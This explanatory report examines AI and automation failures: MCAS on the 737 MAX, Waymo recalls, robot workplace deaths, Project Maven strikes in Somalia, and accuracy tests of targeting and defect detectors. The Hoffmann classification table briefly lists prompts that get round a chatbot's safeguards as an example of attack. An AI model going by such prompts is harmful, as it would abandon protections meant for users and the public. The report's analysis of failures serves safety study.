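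Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the sensor on the Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to a stall. The pilots raised it again with a switch on the control column. A few seconds later MCAS reacted to the same false reading and pushed the nose down again. The pilots corrected it more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals it gave pilots. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew landed safely after turning off the electric motor through which MCAS acted.

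By the time of the Ethiopian crash, airlines had told pilots to use those cut-off switches. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They appear to have turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that little of the problem depends on machine learning. MCAS worked as specified, but the specification did not allow for a faulty sensor reading. A neural network given the same single reading could have failed in the same way. Each aircraft also carried a second sensor whose reading would have exposed the error, much as the Cruise taxi's camera had the pedestrian's legs in view.

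### A packing robot and a haul truck

In November 2023, an industrial robot crushed a man to death at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea. The man worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot's sensor before a test run. Many news reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box. Exponent (2026) gives the same explanation and, in a list of common kinds of AI failure, uses the death as an example of a perception or sensor error.

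South Korean police gave the Associated Press a different account within days of the accident, saying that the machine simply lifted boxes onto pallets and was not an advanced robot with AI. Security footage showed the man near it with a box in his hands, and the box had probably triggered its sensor. If so, the sensor detected a real box, and the robot had no way of taking the man into account. These were early statements, not the findings of a completed inquiry, but they came from people who had seen the footage.

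Whichever account is right, the arm could move with force while a man was within its reach. Factories normally prevent this with a fence and an interlock, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. Workers can also lock the power off during repairs. But a technician may need the robot powered on to check a sensor, and then other measures, such as a very low speed limit, have to replace some of these protections. The public accounts do not establish which protections the plant had or whether anyone had turned them off. The death is better described as a maintenance accident with inadequate protection than as an AI failure.

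Better perception might also have done little to prevent a 2014 collision at a mine in Western Australia. A driverless haul truck turned across the path of a water cart, a vehicle with a human driver that sprays roads to keep down dust. The state's mining regulator found that the truck detected the cart and responded, but its speed and reaction time made a collision unavoidable. At such mines, central software assigns each truck a route, and the regulator criticised how the mine had managed changes to those routes. The failure was mainly one of communication, because the control system held the truck's planned route but the cart's driver did not know which way the truck would turn.

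### Waymo, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Since 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has examined several repeated errors by Waymo's cars. Much of the technical detail comes from Waymo's own recall reports, which are brief and include little of the underlying data.

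In one set of errors, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too soon. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The cars had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The rule had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, a car waiting for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive past to get out of the way.

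This resembles the accidents Perrow described, in which parts interact in a way nobody planned. Courtesy towards buses is sensible, and a new prediction method might well be better overall. An engineer who tested either alone could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo began deploying the new release widely in mid-September. Through its own monitoring, the company found the first known event, on 22 September, which did not lead to a traffic citation. NHTSA (2025) opened its inquiry in October after a media report of one incident. That month, Waymo's engineers traced the cause while studying a rise in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

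The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

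Here the software deferred to a remote worker, as it should in doubtful cases under Chow's rule, and the worker made the mistake. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus. A remote worker's answer can override a correct stop, so the car's safety depends partly on the quality of those answers. An update that made the cars wait longer for buses would not prevent such a mistake if a remote worker could still tell them that there was no active bus.

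In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That suggests some improvement, but citations are an incomplete measure, since the event of 22 September did not result in one.

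Waymo's cars also drove into freeway roadworks. In Phoenix in April 2026, they six times drove past signs closing a ramp, five of those times on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which may have occurred together. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave more weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The first is a failure in analysing information, and the second is a failure in choosing an action.

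The incidents came in clusters, probably because many cars with the same software encountered the same cones. A fleet of thousands is therefore a weaker test than its size suggests. If 1,000 cars pass one set of roadworks safely, that shows only that the software can handle that layout. Because the cars share software, one mistake can also repeat within hours, before anyone has diagnosed it.

Waymo stopped most of this driving by restricting its cars' use of freeways. It updated the software in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The problem recurred in the autumn, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. In another incident, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try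 to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. This resembles unheeded harm, because the car drove into the water after its software had detected the danger. But the software's designers may have chosen slowing down as the response to possible floodwater, in which case the software followed a bad rule.

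NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. In its summary, NHTSA does not identify a fault in the car. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. This could also have surprised a careful human driver. Investigators would need to establish the car's speed and whether it should have slowed down more near a school at drop-off time.

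### Which repairs addressed the cause

The companies' repairs ranged from changing one rule to keeping the vehicles away from a whole class of roads.

| Case | Repair | Match with the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Keep an object's movement history when its label changes; brake fully to soften a collision; restore the second operator and monitor attention | Close |
| Cruise | Recall of software that could choose to pull over when the car should stay still | Close for the decision to move; less clear for the failure to recognise a trapped person |
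| 737 MAX | Compare both sensors and disable MCAS if they disagree; let it act only once per event; train pilots | Close |
| Waymo, school buses | Stop the rule about blocking priority vehicles from overriding the duty to wait | Close for that rule, but it did not cover wrong answers from remote staff |
| Waymo, roadworks | Better recognition of construction zones and new priorities; later, no freeway driving | Partial, since the incidents returned |
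| Waymo, floods | Avoid fast roads at times and places with a high flood risk | Reduces exposure but leaves the car's response unchanged |

In the closest matches, investigators could point to an explicit rule. Uber's software was programmed to discard an object's history, and MCAS was programmed to ignore the second sensor. A programmer can reverse such a rule and check the result. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune. The claim is plausible, but it concerns the crash that Uber's engineers had studied most closely and does not show how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

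Recognising roadworks is a more open-ended task because crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many different ways. An update that covers the arrangements seen in May may miss one that appears in October. The recall documents do not show whether the autumn incidents had the same cause as those in spring. Either way, Waymo was wrong to judge the cars ready to return to freeways.

Cruise's repair is the hardest to evaluate. The company told NHTSA that the fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, and it recalled 950 vehicles. Staying still after such a collision would have prevented the dragging even if the software never identified the person. But stopping can also be dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing, so the car still needs a way to tell when it should move. Cruise suspended its public service for a long period after the crash,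 so there is little road experience from which to judge the change.

Restrictions are cruder than repairs, but they work without a full diagnosis. A car that never enters a freeway cannot drive into freeway roadworks, whatever the fault in its software, and a factory fence protects people from a robot in the same way. Restrictions are much harder to apply in war, because an armed force cannot keep everyone it might harm away from its weapons, and an enemy may force it to keep using a system it doubts. The Gettysburg could not simply have switched off its air defences under missile attack, as Waymo could withdraw from freeways by accepting longer journeys.

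Civilian accidents also tend to receive more public scrutiny. The NTSB published a second-by-second account of the Tempe crash, and California barred Waymo from freeways two days after the last cluster of incidents. The Pentagon had released no findings on Minab almost nine months after the strike. But public investigators depend heavily on companies for data, and they often get involved after the harm has occurred. When Uber's car killed Herzberg, Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of self-driving cars before companies tested them on its roads. The NTSB criticised the state for failing to develop one after her death.

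## Counts of harm from systems in use

The rate at which AI systems cause harm is the number of harms divided by the number of miles, shifts or strikes in which harm could have occurred. Several organisations count the harms, but few know the number to divide by, and the organisations disagree about what to count as a failure.

### The AI Incident Database

The broadest count comes from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection built mainly from news reports. It opened in November 2020 and by October 2025 held more than 1,200 incidents of harm and near misses. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the database to classify the ways AI leads to harm.

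The centre's analysts had already examined more than 200 incidents. For each one, they traced the events from the system's use to the harm and required a direct link between the system's behaviour and it. Hoffmann grouped the recurring patterns into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. Because the analysts had not chosen those incidents at random, Hoffmann then tested the scheme on a random sample of 200.

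| Mechanism | Intentional? | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images |
| Misuse | Yes | A user does harm with a system built for something else | Criminals writing malware with ChatGPT |
| Attack | Yes | An outsider makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | No | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition |
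| Failure of human oversight | No | Supervisors do not catch or overrule a bad output | Staff who accepted software's false accusations of cheating in a language test |
| Integration harm | No | The system works, but does damage in its setting | Gunshot detectors in Chicago that slowed the police response to emergency calls |

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, but Hoffmann could not tell which, because outsiders seldom know what model someone used. Most incidents involved unintentional harm. The shares of the six mechanisms add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several.

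With a random sample of 200, the true share of AI failures in the database could be from about 38% to 51%. The share in the world could be well outside that range. Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalists and so contains too many attention-grabbing incidents and probably too few integration harms. Hoffmann also classified doubtful cases as unintentional, which makes the unintentional group somewhat larger.

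The definitions are a particular problem for military systems. Hoffmann classifies AI for targeting as harm by design, since its developers and users both intend harm. That is reasonable for a strike on an enemy soldier, but if the software picks out the wrong house, the family inside is harmed by an error, which readers might miss if they looked only at the total for AI failures. The scheme does allow a second label for such a case, and Hoffmann acknowledges that systems designed for harm can also fail.

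Entries in the database also vary widely in how many people they involve. Lavender, which reportedly listed 37,000 people, has its own entry, and a single wrongful arrest might too. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many people AI has hurt.

The database also doesn't record how much people use AI. It gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, and Hoffmann takes the recent surge as a sign that prevention may be falling short. But if the number of incidents doubles while use triples, the average use has become safer. The lack of usage data also weakens Hoffmann's conclusion that the risk of harm is only weakly related to a model's capabilities. The incidents show that simple, single-purpose systems can do serious damage, but comparing their risk with that of advanced models requires knowing how many of each are in use, and for what.

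### Robots at work

In 1979 a robot arm at an American car plant struck and killed a worker who was retrieving parts. The robot kept working, and nobody found the body for another 30 minutes. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies this as the first robot-related death in the country. Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of fatal injuries at work and found 41 robot-related deaths over those 26 years.

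The census has no code for robots, and robots have no agreed definition. Layne therefore searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne thinks the total is probably too low, because some descriptions were very brief and the search left out words such as "manipulator". IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. A broader definition of "robot" might explain the difference.

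In 32 of Layne's 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit the victim. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The man killed at the South Korean packing plant in 2023 was doing similar work. Most of the robots seem to have been traditional industrial machines, so these deaths are mainly evidence about safeguards such as fences and power switches, and provide little evidence about perception errors in software.

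The share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but maintenance may have been just as deadly in the 1990s and recorded less often. Descriptions became more detailed over the same time. The share that named the type of robot rose from 53% to 91%, partly because from 2011 the census gave officials much more room to write.

The number of deaths hardly changed, at seven to nine in each five-year period (six years for the first). Meanwhile, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but measuring the fall would require knowing how many robots were in American workplaces and how many hours people spent near them.

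*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counts injuries using the records of a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases and accepted 1,076 as robot-related. Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped. They may have, but the counts are not adjusted for hours worked near robots, and a change in Ohio's factory employment would also affect them.

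"Robot-related" is a loose description of these injuries, which mostly reflect the hazards of working beside a machine. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power, so its software cannot have made a mistake at that moment. Only 34 claims, or 3.2%, involved robots that the reviewers classed as autonomous or automatic, though they could not classify the robots in another 21%.

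In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot-related cases from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to the federal workplace safety regulator. They ask for more structured and detailed descriptions. For deaths, NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), an overview updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's study, whose data end in 2017.

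### Driverless cars and human drivers

Data on harm are best for driverless cars, because their operators know how far the cars have driven. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Hoffmann notes that NHTSA found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system returned control to the driver less than a second before the collision. If the rule had counted only systems still on at impact, all of these crashes would have been attributed to the driver.

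The crash reports do not include mileage, but Waymo publishes its own mileage figures. Its researchers have reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than they estimate for human drivers in the same areas. This is probably the strongest evidence in any field covered here that automation can reduce average harm, although Waymo has an interest in the result.

Comparing the crash rates of self-driving taxis and human drivers requires an accurate count of human crashes. People often don't report a scraped bumper, while a company under a reporting order has to, so comparing all crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are. Crashes that cause an injury or inflate an airbag are a better measure because fewer of them go unrecorded. The roads and weather must also match, since a taxi that avoids freeways and snow drives in easier conditions than the average driver.

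Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a self-driving fleet has a lower death rate than American roads overall, which have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. If its software changed along the way, the earlier miles might no longer count.

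A system that lowers the average rate of harm can also fail in new ways. Suppose human drivers would have 200 injury crashes over a certain distance and a driverless fleet has 50. If a faulty update adds 30 more, the fleet is still much safer overall. But if all 30 happen beside school buses, children getting off those buses may be worse off than before. A fault may also go uncounted until it causes a crash. The school-bus violations that led to Waymo's 2025 recall caused no collisions, so a crash count would not have included them.

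### Somalia before and after Maven

No armed force publishes the equivalent of a crash rate for AI-assisted strikes. The closest substitute comes from Airwars, the group that identified the dead at Minab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after December 2017, when US special forces there began using Project Maven's computer vision. Airwars produced the analysis with The Intercept, which published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

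The article describes a strike in Syria in October 2019, when US special forces raided the home of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

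Maven may have made no error at Barisha. Its task was to find vehicles, and it found one, so a test of vehicle detection would have counted this as a success. Somebody had to judge separately whether the people inside were a threat, and that judgment was wrong if Barakat's account is true.

Airwars compared the two years before Maven arrived in Somalia with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in its summary of the Intercept article.

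| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated from the counts) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

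Airwars builds its counts from local reports, news and official statements. It grades a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if at least two credible sources report it and US forces probably carried out a strike nearby, and as "weak" if it has only one source. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths in the campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only claims that are fair or that the United States has confirmed. The United States has confirmed five deaths. Much of the data from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so some differences over time might reflect who was collecting it.

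The main difficulty is that US rules changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules applied for more than a third of the "before" period, so that period does not reflect the old rules alone.

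Airwars' counts are consistent with Maven, or something else besides the looser rules, having either saved lives or cost them. If the rules alone would have raised the toll to 0.6 deaths per strike, the actual figure of 0.52 would mean that some other factor had saved lives, whereas if they would have raised it only to 0.45, some other factor had cost lives. Maven could also have added to the deaths without making any single strike more dangerous, by helping the military find more targets.

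Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, a more careful claim than the two headlines suggest. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but nothing in the Somali figures supports that. Testing Palantir's claim properly would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

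### Harms that never reach a record

The Pentagon may not always know whether AI helped select the target of a strike that killed a civilian. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official, Schuyler Moore, said that machine learning had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that Airwars researchers have reviewed hundreds of US military assessments of civilian harm, none of which examined the technology used to choose the target.

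A harm enters a count of AI failures only if someone notices it, someone connects it to the system and someone records it. If H harms occur and these steps have probabilities n, a and r, the expected count is

H × n × a × r.

Suppose a factory robot injures 100 people. Others notice 90% of the injuries, connect 80% of those to the robot and record half of those, which gives a count of 36. Suppose a targeting program contributes to 1,000 wrongful deaths, but outsiders recognise only 10% of them as wrongful, connect 10% of those to the program and record half of those, which gives a count of five. Judged by these counts, the robot appears about seven times as dangerous as the program, even though the program harmed ten times as many people, and far more severely.

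The failures that are hardest to detect are therefore the most under-reported, and this bias affects every record described here to some degree. It is weakest for deaths at work, because a death in a factory prompts an official inquiry and the robot is usually beside the body. It is probably strongest for targeting. At Barisha, Barakat knew about the attack at once, but the public did not learn of Maven's role until 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so for about seven years any list of harms involving AI would have omitted the attack.

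Errors can also stay hidden when each victim sees only their own case. Hoffmann describes a program in Arkansas that set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and set the wrong hours for more than 19% of these people. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the software company found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. A controller that slightly overdoses a chemical at every plant where it runs could escape notice in the same way.

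Records can also include cases that don't belong in them. The South Korean robot death, which many news reports blamed on AI, is probably one example. Reviewers in Ohio rejected more than half of the claims they found by keyword search. In a war, an armed group has reasons to describe its dead fighters as civilians. Airwars discounted 14 of 99 alleged incidents in Somalia because the dead were combatants or someone else was probably responsible. These errors are easier to correct than omissions because there is a case to check.

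Counts of harm are more likely to omit cases that officials don't disclose. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents listed seven reports of harm from the first half of 2019 alone. In 2025, the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). If recorded deaths fall from now on, the loss of that information may be part of the reason.

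Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. If one group finds 40 harms, another independently finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the first group found 40% of the second group's harms. Its own 40 would therefore be about 40% of a total of 100. But lists of AI harms are rarely independent. Most draw on the same news reports, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Harms that nobody noticed are on neither list. Finding those requires checking a random sample of the system's outputs against the facts, including outputs that drew no complaint.

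## Tests of the systems: accuracy, confidence and judgement

Testers can find errors that no incident record contains, because they know the right answer to every case they set. They can also compare a system's confidence with its accuracy, which investigators of a single accident cannot do. But test results apply only to the kinds of cases the testers chose.

### Target recognition

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With the second sensor, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence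 was about 90%.

Chow's rule, under which a program defers to a person when its confidence is below a threshold, would fail with confidence that high. If deferring does a tenth as much harm as a wrong action, the threshold is 90%. A program that reported just over 90% confidence would act alone and be wrong three times in four, so acting would do 7.5 times as much harm on average as deferring.

Simpson gave round numbers in a talk and did not give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test does not show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. This is only partly convincing, because the design of common neural networks can itself produce high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

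Better data would still help, but armed forces have trouble getting it. They may have many images of a weapon from overhead but hardly any from other angles, and Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Developers increasingly add artificial images made from real ones, but these may not reproduce the conditions that cause problems.

The best-known accuracy figures for Project Maven date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, states that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven was trained largely on data from deserts and did worse elsewhere.

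If these figures are the share of real objects found, Maven missed 40 in 100 and the analysts missed 16. Together they could find more than either did alone. They would both miss only about six objects in 100 if their misses were unrelated. But if Maven missed everything that the analysts missed, such as vehicles under camouflage nets, using it would make the search faster without finding any more objects.

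The figures do not include how often Maven reported an object that was not there, which matters more to a civilian. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from Katrina Manson's book on the project that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong at first. The special forces who received the software found it useless and disconnected it, though it later noticed a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed. The later figure of 60% is not evidence that Maven improved, because it seems to be the share of objects found, whereas the Somalia figure is the share of detections that were wrong.

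Developers can adapt a system to new conditions if they have data from those conditions. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US staff collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find useful targets. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 targets to Ukraine on its busiest day, but that number does not measure accuracy.

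No later accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, and its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as telling objects from other things "with high accuracy". The agency has since written formal criteria for evaluating such models and accredited two models, one from its Maven program, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation shows that someone inside the agency has examined a model, but outsiders need the error rates to judge whether the standard is high enough. Those rates are hard to get because Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

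The army has also tested Maven in exercises. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps began with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Exercises like this test whether the whole chain works, which a set of labelled images cannot do. But the tank was correctly labelled in the database, and no civilians lived beside it. An exercise would have to include schools listed as barracks to test for the error at Minab.

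### Factory inspection

Much more is public about software that looks for defects in manufactured goods. Developers usually train these detectors only on pictures of good items, because defects are rare and varied. The detector then scores each new picture by how far it departs from normal.

The usual measure of success is the percentage chance that a detector gives a randomly picked defective item a higher score than a randomly picked good one. Guessing gets 50 and a perfect detector gets 100. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of 15 products and materials, the best detectors are close to 100. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) reports 99.7 for a retrained version of one of them, INP-Former.

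They then retrained it on a newer collection, MVTec AD 2, and its score fell to 63.4. For wall plugs it was 46, slightly worse than guessing. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues built the collection because detectors scored too high on the old one to be told apart (*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, 2025). It includes transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary a lot even without defects, and extremely small defects. The score fell mostly because the new task was harder. The fall was not purely a case of distribution shift, because the detector had trained on defect-free examples of the new products. A factory manager who knew only the score of 99.7 would have had no warning of the added difficulty.

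A change in lighting alone can also make detectors perform worse. MVTec, the company that hosts the collection, keeps the answers to two of its test sets hidden. One set shows items under regular lighting and the other shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so any difference between the scores comes from the light. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well each detector marks the defective area while wrongly marking few defect-free pixels.

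| Detector | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD-S | 40.0 | 25.3 |
| PatchCore | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| INP-Former, default setting | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| INP-Former, simplified setting | 37.1 | 34.0 |

EfficientAD-S outperforms both versions of INP-Former under regular lighting but does worse than both under varied lighting. A plant that chose between them on a test in good light could buy the one whose performance drops more when a lamp fails. The comparison between detectors is rough because they used images of different sizes, but each detector's drop in performance under varied lighting is more reliable. Liang and Osorio Rivera broke down INP-Former's results on the public test images by type of lighting. Underexposure made the results worse and overexposure hardly affected them, but each condition had only 4 to 12 good items per product.

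A change of product can lower a detector's scores even more. A version of INP-Former trained on a different collection scored 69 on MVTec AD and 51 on VisA, another standard collection, where its score was barely better than guessing. After Liang and Osorio Rivera adjusted about 5% of its parameters using the new products, it scored 98 and 94. The adjustment took only a quarter of the usual number of passes through the training images, but someone has to know that the detector needs it.

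Other tests alter the image but not the product in it. In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025), a detector called CFLOW-AD scored 91.6 on clean images and averaged 57.1 under four simulated changes, such as blur and altered contrast. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), new backgrounds behind the same products lowered detectors' scores by between 1.7 and 16 points and sometimes changed which detector scored highest. Simulated changes are easy to control but may be harsher or milder than those caused by a dirty lens or a replacement camera.

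In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025), a detector given images with altered brightness or contrast tended to mark the whole object or background as defective. A plant would notice if every item failed inspection. Missed defects are harder to notice, and small ones often went undetected even on the older collection, where INP-Former scores 99.7. When Liang and Osorio Rivera set an alarm threshold two standard deviations above the average score of good items, 36% of the 250 images with the smallest defects fell below it. They used one threshold for all products, and a plant would probably do better with a separate threshold for each. The overall score also gives a hairline crack in a brake part the same weight as a large scratch, though the crack can be more dangerous.

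### Simple questions, asked many times

General models such as GPT and Claude can also look at images, so companies can use them to read gauges or check photographs without training a special detector. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on questions most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four questions. The questions in each group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

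The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a group of four questions, with four tries per question. On that measure the top five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%. The weakest model, the small and fast Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 69% to 19%.

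The error rate per answer was about 3%, not the 14% that an average of 86% might suggest, and it is the number to use when estimating a system's daily mistakes. The lower figure matters more for safety because it shows how far a successful trial can be trusted. If an engineer asks Claude Opus 5.5 one of these questions once and gets the right answer, there is still about a three in ten chance that the model would make a mistake somewhere in 16 tries at that question and its close variants. A machine that reads the same kind of gauge all year, in slightly different light and from slightly different angles, will get far more than 16 tries.

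Repeating a question does not eliminate errors. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries, so it failed the same few questions nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from those it sometimes got right. Taking the majority answer from repeated tries could help with the inconsistent ones, but it would only make a consistent error look better supported.

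A second model from another company may also be a weaker check than it seems. In one group of four questions about space and position, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models got that variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries and made only 11 mistakes on the other three questions combined.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects, and they repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors, because a model that misreads a dial then reasons from the wrong number. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on vision.

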